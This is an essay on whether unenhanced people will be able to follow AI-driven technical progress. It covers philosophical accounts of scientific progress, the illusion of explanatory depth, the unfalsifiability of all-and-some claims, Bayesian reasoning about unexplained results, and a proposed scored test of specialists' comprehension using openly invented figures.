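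Philosophers disagree about whether a result that nobody understands is progress. Heidari and Mohseni describe two views. Alexander Bird holds that science progresses by accumulating knowledge, so every correct new result counts. Finnur Dellsén holds that it progresses when scientists come to grasp how to correctly explain or predict more of the world. Heidari and Mohseni take Dellsén's view to imply that an archive of correct results that no one can explain is only potential progress.

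If scientific progress consists in scientists' understanding, and the scientists are human, then it can't outrun human understanding, however many theorems machines prove. Many unexplained results would then amount to a slowdown, whereas on Bird's view they would be rapid progress that people had failed to follow. The two sides could agree on what the machines had produced and what people could explain, and still disagree about whether the prediction had come true. It is safer to state the prediction in terms of results, which both sides can count. This also fits Kurzweil's own phrase, "technical progress", since an engineer may reasonably say that technology has advanced when a new drug works, whether or not anyone knows why.

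Dellsén's definition, as Heidari and Mohseni report it, covers grasping how to explain *or* predict, so the Babylonian astronomers would presumably earn some credit for predicting eclipses.

### Why asking people is not enough

Psychologists have found a good reason not to measure explanation by asking specialists whether they understand a result, although that would be the easiest method. People tend to think they understand how things work in more detail than they do. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this tendency the illusion of explanatory depth and reported twelve studies of it in *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002).

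In the first study, sixteen graduate students at Yale rated their understanding of a long list of devices and other things on a scale from 1 to 7. Each then wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of the devices worked, from a set that included zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks, and rated their understanding again. Next they answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, such as how to pick the lock, and gave another rating. Finally, they read an expert's explanation and rated once more how much they had known at the start.

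The ratings fell after the students tried to explain the devices, and fell further after the test question. Nobody had taught them anything by then, but they had found out how little they could say. Later studies in the series found the illusion much weaker for other kinds of knowledge, including facts such as national capitals, procedures such as baking biscuits, and the plots of films. Rozenblit and Keil suggest that people confuse seeing the parts of a device with knowing how they work together.

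These students were not specialists in locks, so we can't infer from the experiment how far a number theorist overrates her grasp of a proof. Reviewers and seminar audiences have probably corrected some of her overconfidence. But if people tend to overrate their understanding, surveys could fail to detect the predicted change for years, because specialists would still say they were keeping up after they had stopped. Fluent explanations from AI might make this worse, since a reader can find an account clear and still be unable to defend it.

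Heidari and Mohseni would have other people do the testing. Universities and journals already question researchers through examinations, job talks and peer review, and Heidari and Mohseni think this questioning should test whether researchers can defend their work without AI. Their own paper discloses that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, drafted the section on verified and understood findings from Mohseni's outline. By their standard, this doesn't matter much if they can both defend the distinction between verified and understood findings when challenged.

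### Using it and extending it

Using a result is the least demanding way to follow it. A person only has to get the right outcome in familiar conditions, as a patient does by taking lithium on schedule. Someone who can explain a thing may still be unable to use it, as when a person understands how a piano makes its sound but cannot play one.

Extending a result is much harder. It requires adapting a method to a problem it was not made for, or repairing it when it fails. One could measure this by giving specialists a problem that a new method solves only after modification, and counting how many solve it. They should try it both with and without an AI assistant, because people disagree about whether someone using one counts as unenhanced.

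Results can differ between the two settings. Heidari and Mohseni cite an experiment in which people learned a new programming library, some of them with AI help. Later, those who had used AI did worse on conceptual questions and on finding faults in code, and they had not saved a significant amount of time. This was one experiment with one kind of task, but the result is what one would expect if an assistant let people use something without learning enough to repair it.

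The comprehension prediction is weakest if "follow" means "use". Companies want customers, so they have good reason to make products that people can operate, and a technology may become easier to use as its workings become harder to explain. Heidari and Mohseni mention a warning from James Evans and Eamon Duede that AI may give us control over nature faster than it gives us understanding. People would then use new technology as fast as it arrived, but find out what they had missed only when something broke.

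### Directing what people do with it

Directing progress means deciding which questions researchers pursue, what they do with the answers, and when they stop. Heidari and Mohseni want these decisions to stay with people who can be held accountable. The public and its institutions would set the goals and uses of research, and researchers would judge hypotheses, methods and interpretations.

They consider the objection that a perfect AI would know what we value and could choose for us. They compare this AI to a machine that could predict an election with certainty. An elected winner's authority comes from citizens debating and voting, so the prediction could not replace the vote. A community that let a machine choose its research would skip the debate in which it decides what it cares about, even if the machine chose well.

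Direction is the hardest of the five to measure, because nobody can see whether a researcher chose a hypothesis or just accepted the one at the top of the AI's list. Heidari and Mohseni therefore ask for a named person who is responsible for each research question, can give reasons for pursuing it, and has real power to reject the AI's proposal. One could count how often these people reject proposals, but a low count may mean that the proposals are good or that the person is approving them unread. Occasionally inserting a bad proposal and checking whether anyone rejects it would be more informative.

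People can direct things that they can't explain. In his 1998 replies, Vinge imagined a superhuman mind whose conscious part is not much deeper than a person's. It would make decisions using what a vast unconscious organisation passed up to it, rather like a person with extraordinarily good intuition. Damien Sullivan, another participant in the debate, thought that companies already worked this way, with an ordinary chief executive relying on more thinking than any one mind could do. A person can also understand something and have no say in it, like an engineer who knows exactly how a weapon works but cannot stop her government from building it.

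Heidari and Mohseni doubt that direction can survive for long without explanation, because people can't contest or correct what they don't understand. The surgical patient controls the decision while knowing almost nothing about ether, but she relies on an anaesthetist who knows much more and will answer her questions. Even he relies on a long record of patients who woke up. If nobody could tell her the risks, her consent would mean much less.

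### Who has to follow

If following progress means that each unenhanced person must understand everything, people fell behind long ago. Von Neumann had already noticed this in mathematics. By 1998, Sullivan had heard that no one person could fully understand a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel, and he concluded that the Singularity had, in a sense, already happened.

The result is similar if the standard is whether the general public can follow progress. Alexander Chislenko, who also commented on Vinge's claim, wrote that most people had never even tried to understand how technical civilisation was changing, and that for them the point of unpredictability had already arrived. Kurzweil was writing about the decades to come, so he can't have meant something that had already happened by 1998.

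For specialists, following progress could mean that each understands everything in a narrow area, or only that they understand it between them. Heidari and Mohseni choose the second meaning. They accept that a group can understand something no member grasps as a whole, as the makers of an airliner do when one team knows the engines and another the wings. But they heed the philosopher Kenneth Boyd's warning that group understanding becomes empty if no member has to grasp anything. So they also require that human members understand the pieces, and that the community as a whole can check and contest the result.

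To test whether a field collectively understands a large result, an examiner could pick steps from it at random and ask the field to send someone who can defend each one. The examiner would also have to ask how the steps fit together, because a hundred people might each be able to defend their own step even if nobody knew why the steps add up to a proof.

Heidari and Mohseni discuss two objections that would make the test much easier to pass. The first is that scientists have always relied on experts they couldn't follow, so they may as well rely on AI. They reply that when one scientist relies on another, somebody in the community still understands the result and can answer questions about it. If no human understands an AI's output, no human can answer those questions. The second objection is that AI systems might themselves count as members of the scientific community, in which case a field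 could pass the test even if no human in it understood anything. Heidari and Mohseni leave open whether AI systems count, because they are concerned with human understanding, which is also what the prediction is about.

Science continues even though few physicists can derive the results that their instruments depend on, and few researchers could do their statistics by hand. Heidari and Mohseni argue that this knowledge usually passed to somebody else, such as a toolmaker or a statistician, whom others could consult. They fear that a task will move to a machine and leave no such person behind. They also require each generation to train the next, so a field could fall behind without any new discovery if the last person who could defend an old one retired.

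## Why ordinary observations do not settle the prediction

If specialists in 2050 can explain every new result in their fields, someone who believes the comprehension prediction can say that people will fall behind later. If specialists can explain none of the new results, someone who rejects the prediction can say that they will catch up in 2051. Neither reply is a logical mistake, and both would work in any other year.

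### The logical form

Both replies work because the prediction combines "some" with "all". It claims that there is some time T such that, at all later times t, no unenhanced person p can follow technical progress:

∃T ∀t ∀p (t > T → ¬F(p, t))

Here F(p, t) means that person p can follow progress at time t, in the chosen sense of "follow". Denying the prediction means claiming that, for every time, there is a later time when some unenhanced person can follow progress.

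The philosopher Karl Popper held that a hypothesis is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. "All ravens are black" qualifies because one white raven would refute it, although no number of black ravens could prove it. "A white raven exists" does not qualify, even though one sighting would prove it, because after any failed search the bird might still be somewhere else. Popper didn't think this made the claim meaningless. It is the denial of a good scientific hypothesis, and anyone who understands the hypothesis presumably understands its denial.

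J. W. N. Watkins, in *Between Analytic and Empirical* (1957), applied Popper's ideas to what he called "all-and-some" statements, which have the form "for all … there exists some …". One example is "every substance has a solvent". Nobody can prove it, because nobody can test every substance. Nobody can refute it either, because a substance that no liquid has dissolved so far may dissolve in a new one. The denial, that some substance has no solvent, also can't be proved or refuted. In *A Rejoinder To Professor Hempel's Reply* (1958), Watkins traced this to a difference between "soluble" and "insoluble". Dissolving a substance once shows that it is soluble, but failing to dissolve it, however many times, can't show that it is insoluble.

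The prediction that some technical results will be beyond unenhanced human comprehension has the same form as "some substance has no solvent". Deutsch's view that people can understand anything explicable has the form of "every substance has a solvent". If one person explains a result, that shows people can understand it, but no number of failed attempts can prove that they can't.

Watkins developed these ideas in *Confirmable and Influential Metaphysics* (1958). In a forum thread about the article, Banno (2020) compares unlimited claims of existence to conspiracy theories, such as the belief that the American military keeps a flying saucer at a secret base. Searching every known base wouldn't refute this belief, because the believer never said the saucer was at one of them. A claim isn't true just because nobody could falsify it, although another participant argued that it must be. If it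 were, the comprehension prediction and its denial would both be true.

### Adding a date and a limit

A date makes it possible to refute the prediction, and an end to the period makes it possible to confirm it as well.

| Claim | Could observation prove it? | Could observation refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| From some time on, no unenhanced person can follow progress | No | No |
| After 2045, no unenhanced person ever explains a new result in number theory | No, because there are always more years to come | Yes, with one explanation |
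| Some day an unenhanced person will explain result X | Yes, with one explanation | No |
| By the end of 2046, no unenhanced specialist has explained any of ten named results | Yes | Yes |

Watkins uses the example of a mermaid to show why limits matter. If she lives in a region you can search completely, you will find her, but if you can search only a random tenth of it, your chance is 0.1. The chance shrinks as the region grows, and if the region has no limit, her existence gives you no reason to expect to see her. The same applies to time. Someone who thinks people are equally likely to fall behind in any of the next ten decades should give a probability of 0.1 to its happening in the coming decade. If the prediction is spread over a thousand decades, that probability falls to 0.001, so a decade in which people keep up is hardly evidence against it.

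The last claim in the table also changes "can explain" to "has explained" and sets a deadline. Watkins makes a similar change in his example of a man who repeatedly fails to find a cure for a disease. If the man gives up, he has in effect refuted the claim that three years of hard research would find a cure. If he never gives up, his belief that a cure exists becomes an article of faith. Watkins adds that such stubbornness is sometimes better for science than accepting defeat. A mathematician who agrees with Deutsch has a reason to keep working on a proof that has baffled her for ten years, while one who believes the depth version may stop and so leave the result unexplained, as she expected.

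Testing a claim with limits gives weaker evidence about the original prediction than it may seem. If specialists explain all ten results by the end of 2046, the dated claim is false, but people might still fall behind in 2060. Similarly, the twentieth century ended without Good's ultraintelligent machine, but this did not refute the idea of an intelligence explosion.

Sometimes a wider theory can supply the missing limits. The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that physicists use an all-and-some hypothesis, that every elementary particle has an antiparticle. Watkins replied that physicists had combined this hypothesis with a description of an experiment and calculated that certain events should appear in the Berkeley cyclotron about once an hour. The comprehension prediction would be easier to test if Kurzweil's theory implied how often specialists should fail to explain a new result in a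 given year, but he doesn't derive any such rate from it.

### Results that nobody has explained yet

Observations that neither prove nor refute the prediction might still make it more or less likely. The first practical obstacle is that a result nobody has understood yet looks the same as one nobody can understand.

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude's help. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, he released about 17 million lines of Lean code, too much for anyone to digest, and the organisation that develops Lean declared full confidence in the proof a day later. Eight days after the announcement, Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI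 Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, described mathematicians as "already scrambling to understand it". Eight days was too little time to justify the "can't" in the title. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* had already reported that Alpöge hoped to simplify and explain the argument.

The best reply is that waiting helps, but only with the depth version of the prediction. If specialists usually explain results of this kind within five years, twenty years without an explanation would be much stronger evidence than eight days. Evidence on the speed version would have to come from the size of the backlog, which a single baffling proof does little to show.

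### Baselines and rewards

A second obstacle is that no one followed all technical progress even before AI. Suppose a survey in 2030 finds that many scientists can't explain the papers they cite. Without a figure from before AI, that finding wouldn't support the prediction, because it wouldn't show whether the problem is new. Heidari and Mohseni note that long before AI, researchers cited papers they had not read. They also cite evidence that when a field publishes more, new ideas have more trouble getting attention and progress slows, which can happen even when people write all the papers.

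Heidari and Mohseni reply that what matters is whether a community is gaining or losing the ability to explain and contest its results. They think AI could cause a different kind of loss from earlier tools. Those tools took over single steps, and people still judged the outcome. AI can take over the whole cycle of research, including the criticism through which people would have found its mistakes.

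It is sensible to look at whether specialists follow new results less well than they used to, but this requires an earlier measurement, which is hard to make afterwards. We can't find out how well specialists in 1990 followed the results of 1990 by testing specialists today, because researchers have had more than thirty years to simplify those results and put them into textbooks. Old results will therefore tend to look easier than new ones even if people follow progress as well as they ever did. A fair comparison would have to test specialists on each year's results after the same delay.

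People may also stop following progress because nobody rewards them for it. A number theorist might be able to work out in two years why a machine's proof holds, but she would have no new theorem, since the machine has already proved it. A university that counts papers might prefer a colleague who had used AI to write twenty. Heidari and Mohseni warn that AI lets researchers publish many papers with almost no effort, and that senior researchers may gain more from working with AI than from training students. A field could therefore explain a smaller share of its results each year even if its members were as capable as before.

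Paying people to explain results could help test whether specialists lack the ability or the incentive to understand them. If a large prize produces an explanation that years of ordinary academic work did not, the specialists had lacked the incentive. If many good mathematicians are paid generously to study a result for years and still can't explain it, weak incentives are a less likely cause. But a prize for one famous proof may draw specialists away from other results, so their success wouldn't show that they can keep up with the rest of their field.

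### Explanations from AI, and who judges them

The AI systems that produce results may also explain them. Suppose a system proves a theorem and teaches the proof to a mathematician over six months. She then defends it to her colleagues without help. It seems right to count her as an unenhanced person following progress. Heidari and Mohseni agree that people can gain real understanding with AI's help, and she would pass their test of defending the work without that help.

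Progress in AI is weak evidence about human comprehension in either direction. A system that proves ten times as many theorems adds to the backlog of proofs that specialists have yet to understand, but if it is also a much better teacher, they may clear the backlog faster. It is harder to decide whether a mathematician understands a proof if they can answer questions about it only while the system is available. Heidari and Mohseni would say that understanding which stays in the machine adds nothing to human understanding, however good the machine's answers are.

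It is also hard to judge whether the candidate has understood the theorem. Her examiners are unenhanced too, so if the theorem is beyond human minds, they can't understand it either. They might accept an account that sounds good but misses the real reason the theorem holds, or reject a correct account because they can't follow it. Heidari and Mohseni advise reviewers not to let fluent prose persuade them, and to tell authors which parts they could not follow. This is good advice for reviewing a paper, but reviewers who can't follow an argument may not know whether it is badly written or beyond their ability.

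Examiners can partly avoid this problem by setting tasks whose outcomes they can check without understanding the result. For example, they might ask the candidate to adapt the proof to a slightly different theorem, then check her answer with Lean. But she might pass such tasks because she has practiced similar problems for a long time, not because she understands why the theorem holds. Failing every task would be stronger evidence that she doesn't understand the proof, because someone who understood it well could probably do something with it.

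### Where enhancement begins

The prediction is about unenhanced people, so its truth depends on which tools a person may use and still count as unenhanced. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that the mind can extend beyond the brain. They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to remember in a notebook that he always carries. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address, while Inga, who has a normal memory, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does the same job for Otto as memory does for Inga. If Inga knew the address before she recalled it, they reason, then Otto knew it before he looked it up, and his notebook is part of his mind.

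Clark and Chalmers don't say this about every tool. Otto always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily and trusts what he finds there without checking. He also accepted each entry when he wrote it down, though they were less sure that this condition was necessary.

A mathematician's own notes meet these conditions about as well as Otto's notebook. A calculator meets the first three if she always carries it, but not the fourth, because she has never seen most of its answers before. An AI tutor fails the condition of automatic trust if she questions it carefully, which makes it more like a colleague than a part of her mind. If she stops checking its answers, the case for counting it as part of her mind gets stronger. She would also be less likely to pass Heidari and Mohseni's test, because she would probably have trouble defending the work without the tutor.

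Even if Clark and Chalmers are right, their argument doesn't determine who is enhanced. One could conclude that anyone with a notebook has an enhanced mind, which leaves almost no unenhanced people. One could equally conclude that human minds have always included outside tools, so a person can use nearly any tool and still count as unenhanced.

| What an unenhanced person may use | What happens to the prediction |
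|---|---|
| Memory and speech only | It came true long ago |
| Pen and paper as well | It is already true of any result that requires a computer to check |
| Ordinary computers, but no AI | It is open, but fewer and fewer researchers may work this way |
| An AI tutor while studying, but not in the examination | It is open |
| AI in the examination too | It can hardly come true |

Under the narrowest definition of "unenhanced", the prediction is already true but not very interesting, because nobody can follow modern mathematics without writing anything down, and nobody could a century ago. Vinge's standard counts a good workstation as enhancement, so there may be no unenhanced scientists left. "No unenhanced scientist can follow progress" would then be true simply because no such scientists exist.

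Under the broadest definition, almost nothing could make the prediction come true. If the candidate may consult an AI system during the examination, she can pass by reading out its answers, as long as the system can put an explanation into words. The prediction would come true only if neither she nor the system could explain some result to the examiners, and even then a company might later build a better system that could.

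The definitions in between are more useful, but people have to choose one in advance. Otherwise, when a mathematician explains a difficult proof after six months with an AI tutor, a believer can save the prediction by calling her enhanced. A sceptic can also cheat, by calling a mathematician unenhanced even though she can't answer anything without her AI assistant, on the grounds that the assistant is only a tool, like a pencil.

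### How much an unexplained result counts

Watkins suggests that to find out whether all swans are white, we should ask a swan keeper whether he has ever seen a swan of another colour, not how many white swans he has seen, even if he has seen hundreds of thousands. Similarly, we should expect to see many unexplained results whether or not the prediction is true, so even a large number of them does not settle it.

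Probability lets us say how much each one counts. Suppose that some result X has been public for a year and nobody yet understands it. Suppose also that the chance of this is 0.9 if the prediction is true and 0.8 if it is false. By Bayes's rule, the observation multiplies the odds that the prediction is true by the ratio of these two chances, called the likelihood ratio:

new odds = old odds × (0.9 / 0.8) = old odds × 1.125

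Someone who began by giving the prediction a 20% chance, which is odds of 1 to 4, should now give it about 22%.

An explanation of X would change the probability of the prediction more than the lack of one. The chance that someone has explained X within the year is 0.1 if the prediction is true and 0.2 if it is false, so an explanation would halve the odds that the prediction is true, lowering its probability from 20% to about 11%. It would take about six unexplained results to offset one explained result.

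Ten unexplained results would multiply the odds by about 3.2 if they were independent, but often they won't be. If one company released all ten as code without a readable explanation, they are closer to a single observation. Selection can weaken the evidence further. If a journalist looks for results that nobody understands and writes about ten of them, readers would see the same article whether the prediction was true or false, as long as ten such results existed. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the article is not evidence for or against the prediction.

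These probabilities are invented, but a simple model of the depth version shows where such numbers might come from and how they would change. Suppose specialists who work steadily on a result within human reach have a one-in-five chance of explaining it each year. The chance that it is still unexplained after one year is then 0.8. Suppose also that, if the prediction is true, half of the results like X are beyond human reach. The chance that X is still unexplained after a year is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9.

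| Years of steady work | Chance of no explanation if the prediction is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | A 20% belief becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.125 | 22% |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 2.0 | 34% |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.11 | 5.2 | 56% |
| 20 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 44 | 92% |

Failure to explain a result is very weak evidence that it is beyond specialists' reach after one year, but strong evidence after twenty years of steady work. This depends on both assumptions behind the table. If specialists had only a one-in-fifty chance each year of explaining a result within their reach, the ratio after twenty years would be about 1.25 instead of 44. If they gave up after two years because nobody paid them, the remaining eighteen years would add no evidence.

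An observation has a large likelihood ratio if it is much more probable when the prediction is true than when it is false. The best candidate would be failure to understand new results after a serious attempt. Suppose researchers pick new results at random, pay good specialists to study them for years with an AI tutor, and then test the specialists without the tutor. The specialists fail on most of the new results but pass on unfamiliar older results of similar length. If this outcome had a probability of 0.6 when the prediction is true and 0.03 when it is false, it would multiply the odds by 20, raising a 20% belief in the prediction to 83%. Success on most of the new results could be equally strong evidence against the prediction.

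The researchers would still have to rule out the possibility that the new results have no explanation. Some theorems may be true for no general reason, and can be proved only by having a computer check millions of separate cases. If an AI system could adapt the proofs to new problems and predict where they would break down, while the specialists could not, it would be more likely that the specialists had failed to understand an explanation than that none existed. A comparison with enhanced people would be more direct, but nobody yet has the kind of brain implant that Kurzweil expects.

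## A version of the prediction that could be scored

There seems to be no public forecasting question on whether people will understand new proofs or discoveries. Forecasters have considered when AI will solve famous problems, whether it will be able to check proofs, and whether it will explain its own choices. Someone could be right about all three and still be wrong about human comprehension.

### What forecasters and surveys have asked

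On the forecasting website Metaculus, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) collects public forecasts of when an AI system working on its own will settle one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, and get the proof into a peer-reviewed journal. In July 2025, the median forecast from sixteen forecasters was July 2036. This could happen without anyone knowing why the theorem holds, as long as the referees were sure that it does. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, might not count even after a journal publishes it, because he worked on it with Claude.

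Another Metaculus question, *Will an AI be able to take arbitrary proofs*, is about checking published proofs by having an AI translate them into a form that a computer can verify. In December 2024, its 127 forecasters gave this an 85% chance of happening before 2030.

A prediction market, *Will an AI solve any important mathematical conjecture before January 1st, 2030?*, comes slightly closer. Its rules call for an article that describes how the AI's approach differs from earlier ones and what it contributed to the solution, such as a new perspective. The writer would have to understand part of the proof to do this well, but wouldn't have to be able to say why the theorem holds.

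The closest survey question is about AI systems' choices. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024) asked researchers whether, with "typical state-of-the-art AI systems in 2028", it would be "possible for users to know the true reasons for systems making a particular choice". "True reasons" meant that the AI "correctly explains its internal decision-making process in a way humans can understand", whether or not the decision itself was correct. Of the 912 people who answered, 20% thought this more likely than not. The median answer was "unlikely", defined as a 10% to 40% chance.

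On a related item, respondents rated the chance that at least some leading systems in 2043 "can be trusted to accurately explain their actions", and the median answer was "even chance". Some of the apparent optimism about the extra fifteen years may come from the wording, since it is easier for *some* systems to meet a standard than for typical ones.

Neither item tests the comprehension prediction. A user might know why a system tried one method of proof before another and still be unable to follow the proof, and a mathematician might fully understand a theorem without knowing how the machine found it. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) described a survey on how AI will affect people's ability to solve problems and think creatively. Those abilities help people follow research, but people could lose some of them and still keep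 up, or keep them and fall behind because there was too much to read.

Even a well-worded survey would collect only opinions, and these can depend heavily on how the question is asked. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports a later round of the survey described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), respondents in the later round gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when they were asked about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. It would be better to test people's understanding of real results.

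### A proposed test

The design below is a proposal, and its numbers are invented. It takes "follow" to mean "explain", and covers one field and one year.

1. Believers and sceptics agree on a field and a year, such as number theory in 2034.
2. Early in 2035, the organisers list every theorem in the field that passed a reliable check during 2034. They use the numbers from a public lottery to pick 100 of them, so that nobody can choose convenient ones.
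3. They recruit and pay specialists who had no part in the work.
4. They give each theorem to two specialists and toss a coin to decide which of them may study it with an AI assistant.
5. Both specialists get the same amount of time, and then both sit the same examination without AI.
6. Independent judges decide whether each candidate has explained the theorem, without knowing who had an assistant.
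7. The prediction comes true if the specialists who studied without AI can explain fewer than 20% of the year's theorems.

Some theorems will be too big for one person to understand. Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* quotes a mathematician as saying that there are already papers that "nobody understands" as a whole, because each of twenty authors knows only their own part. For these theorems, the organisers could let a team share the specialist's time and sit the examination together.

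The time allowed matters because unlimited time would leave the speed version untested. A fair allowance is the field's total reading time divided by the number of new theorems. Suppose 300 number theorists can each spend two months a year reading other people's results, or 600 months in total. If the field verified 2,400 theorems in 2034, each theorem would get a quarter of a month, or about a week. The whole test would then take 200 weeks of study, roughly four years of one person's work, plus the judges' time.

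The examiners would ask why the theorem holds, what would make it fail and what follows from it. For example, a candidate could explain why there are infinitely many prime numbers by giving Euclid's argument. If you multiply together all the primes on any finite list and add one, no prime on the list divides the result, so the list must be missing at least one prime.

An examiner could test whether she knows what would break the proof by asking her to adapt it to primes that are one more than a multiple of 4, such as 5 and 13. The obvious attempt is to multiply the listed primes together, multiply by 4 and add one. Starting from 5, this gives 21, whose prime factors, 3 and 7, are both of the wrong kind. The examiner could then ask about primes that are one *less* than a multiple of 4, where a similar argument works if she subtracts one instead of adding it. Someone who had only memorised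 Euclid's proof would probably have trouble with both tasks.

Heidari and Mohseni recommend assessing doctoral students in similar ways, by having them defend their methods aloud, carry out analyses live and criticise unfamiliar work. They would let each field decide how large a gap between verified and understood findings it can accept. The 20% threshold is also a choice, and the two sides should agree on it before they see any marks.

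The judges will make mistakes, and the organisers can estimate how many by secretly adding some transcripts of good explanations and some of fluent but wrong ones. If the judges pass a fraction f of the wrong explanations and fail a fraction m of the good ones, then

true explained share = (share the judges passed − f) / (1 − f − m)

If the judges pass 10% of candidates, with f at 5% and m at 10%, the true share is only about 6%. When few candidates can give an explanation, even a small number of undeserved passes can push the pass rate well above the true share.

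Anyone who bets on this test will also be betting on what the judges decide, which is not quite the same as what people understand. The Forecasting Research Institute ran into a similar problem with its expert panel, LEAP. A reader's comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* says the institute corrected a figure in its report that had looked like an ordinary probability. The corrected figure is a forecast of a vote, in which the average expert expects 23% of the panel to say that AI in 2030 most closely matches a "rapid" scenario.

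### A worked example

Suppose the judges make no mistakes, and the specialists who studied without AI explain 10 of the 100 theorems. The best estimate is that they could explain 10% of all 2,400, but a different sample might have included easier or harder theorems. Wilson's formula, a standard way of allowing for this, gives a 95% interval of about 5% to 17%. The whole interval is below 20%, so the prediction comes true for number theory in 2034.

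With 100 theorems, the whole interval is below the threshold if the specialists explain 12 or fewer, and above it if they explain 28 or more. A score from 13 to 27 leaves the question undecided. The organisers should announce this rule in advance too, or one side may claim a score of 17 as a win.

Now suppose the specialists who studied with an AI assistant explain 45, which gives an interval of about 36% to 55%. If people may study with AI and still count as unenhanced, the prediction is false for the same field in the same year. The organisers could publish both scores, but anyone betting on the prediction would have to choose one group in advance. The difference between the groups suggests that many of the theorems unaided specialists failed to explain were within human reach, since the assisted candidates had to defend them alone.

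The interval assumes that the theorems are unrelated, which may not be true if one AI system produced many of them with the same method. A specialist who can't follow the method will probably fail on all of them. Suppose the sample falls into groups of five related theorems, with a correlation of 0.5 between outcomes in the same group. The 100 theorems then carry about as much information as

100 / (1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5) ≈ 33

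independent ones. The interval widens to about 4% to 25%, and a score of 10 no longer decides the question. The organisers would have to draw a larger sample or limit how many theorems can come from one source.

### Why one round is not enough

A score of 10% in 2034 would mean little without scores from other years to compare it with, so the organisers would need to repeat the test every few years with the same kind of examination.

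They could also examine the specialists again after a full month of study, using new questions. This would help separate two reasons why the explained share might fall. In the invented results below, the specialists work without AI, and the field always has 600 months of reading time.

| Year | New theorems | Time available for each | Explained in that time | Explained after a full month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
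| 2030 | 600 | One month | 40% | 40% |
| 2032 | 1,200 | Two weeks | 22% | 41% |
| 2034 | 2,400 | One week | 10% | 39% |

This pattern would be strong evidence for the speed version. Specialists given a month for each theorem can still explain about as many as before, so the theorems have not become harder, but the field no longer has a month for each. With 100 theorems in each sample, a fall from 40% to 10% is far too large to be chance, whereas a fall from 40% to 35% could easily be chance.

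If the last column also fell, the theorems would be getting harder to explain, or their authors would be writing less clearly. If the explained share fell while the number of new theorems stayed the same, the speed of discovery could not be the cause, and the organisers might find that the field was losing specialists or training them less well. The speed version would look doubtful if output kept doubling while the explained share held steady or rose, perhaps because of compression.

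A second measure would be the explanation lag, the time between a result and the first explanation, accepted by specialists, of why it holds. The organisers would have to follow the sampled theorems for years after the examination and record when someone explains each one. Averaging these times would be misleading, because any theorem from 2034 that has been explained by 2036 must have been explained within about two years. Recent theorems would therefore seem to have short lags even if most of them remained unexplained. Comparing the share of each year's theorems explained within two years would avoid this problem. If that share fell from half for the theorems of 2030 to a fifth for those of 2034, the lag would be growing.

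People who fall behind may also find it harder to catch up. *Even more on AI and math* predicts that people will not understand many machine-made proofs, if only because they lack the time, and that once they stop keeping up they will fall far behind. This could happen if new proofs build on older ones that nobody has explained. The share of proofs explained after a full month would then fall too, even though people first fell behind for lack of time. Examiners could check whether specialists do worse on theorems that depend on unexplained results.

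### The depth version takes longer

To test the depth version, researchers would keep paying specialists to study the same 100 theorems and would record the total number explained by the end of each year. If some theorems are beyond human reach, the total should level off before it reaches 100. As with a single unexplained result, this would take years to show.

In one hypothetical case, all the theorems are within specialists' reach, and each year they have a 10% chance of explaining each unexplained theorem. In another, half the theorems are beyond their reach, and each year they have a 20% chance of explaining each unexplained theorem in the other half.

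| Years of study | Explained if all are within reach | Explained if half are beyond reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 18% |
| 5 | 41% | 34% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% |
| 20 | 88% | 49% |

The results are identical after one year and still hard to tell apart after five. After twenty years the difference is obvious, but it doesn't prove that any theorem is beyond human comprehension. If the theorems in the second half were very hard but not impossible, each with a 1 in 500 chance of being explained each year, specialists would have explained about 51% of the total after twenty years instead of 49%, a difference too small for any test with 100 theorems to detect.

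### Objections to the test

After a few rounds of examinations, specialists would know what sort of questions to expect, and an AI assistant could drill them in good answers. The examiners should therefore write the questions after the study period has begun, keep them secret, and include some proofs with a deliberately broken step. They could also give a polished explanation to mathematicians from another field and ask them to memorise it. If many of them passed, the examination would be testing memory, and the examiners would need a better one.

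Fields also differ in what they count as a result and an explanation. In number theory, a computer can check a proof, and a good explanation shows why the conclusion must hold. In medicine, a drug might count as a verified result after several successful trials, and an explanation would describe what the drug does in the body. A score of 20% could be alarming in one field and normal in the other, so comparing each field with its own past makes more sense than ranking fields against one another.

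When results from different fields are pooled, the share that specialists explain could fall even if it hasn't fallen in any one field. Suppose specialists explain 80% of results in one field and 20% in another, and each field produces 100 results a year. The combined share is 50%. If the second field triples its output and the share in each field stays the same, the combined share drops to 35%.

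A random sample may contain mostly results that nobody needs to understand, which is the objection I find hardest to answer. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the mathematician Daniel Litt imagines a library, written by superintelligent AIs, that contains every possible proof. Most of a hundred volumes taken at random would presumably be dull, and it would hardly matter that number theorists couldn't explain them.

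This could reverse the verdict in the worked example. If 10 of the 100 theorems are important, and the specialists explain 8 of those but only 2 of the other 90, they have explained 10% of the sample but 80% of the important theorems. Even with only ten important theorems, the 95% interval for the 80% figure runs from about 49% to 94%, far above the threshold.

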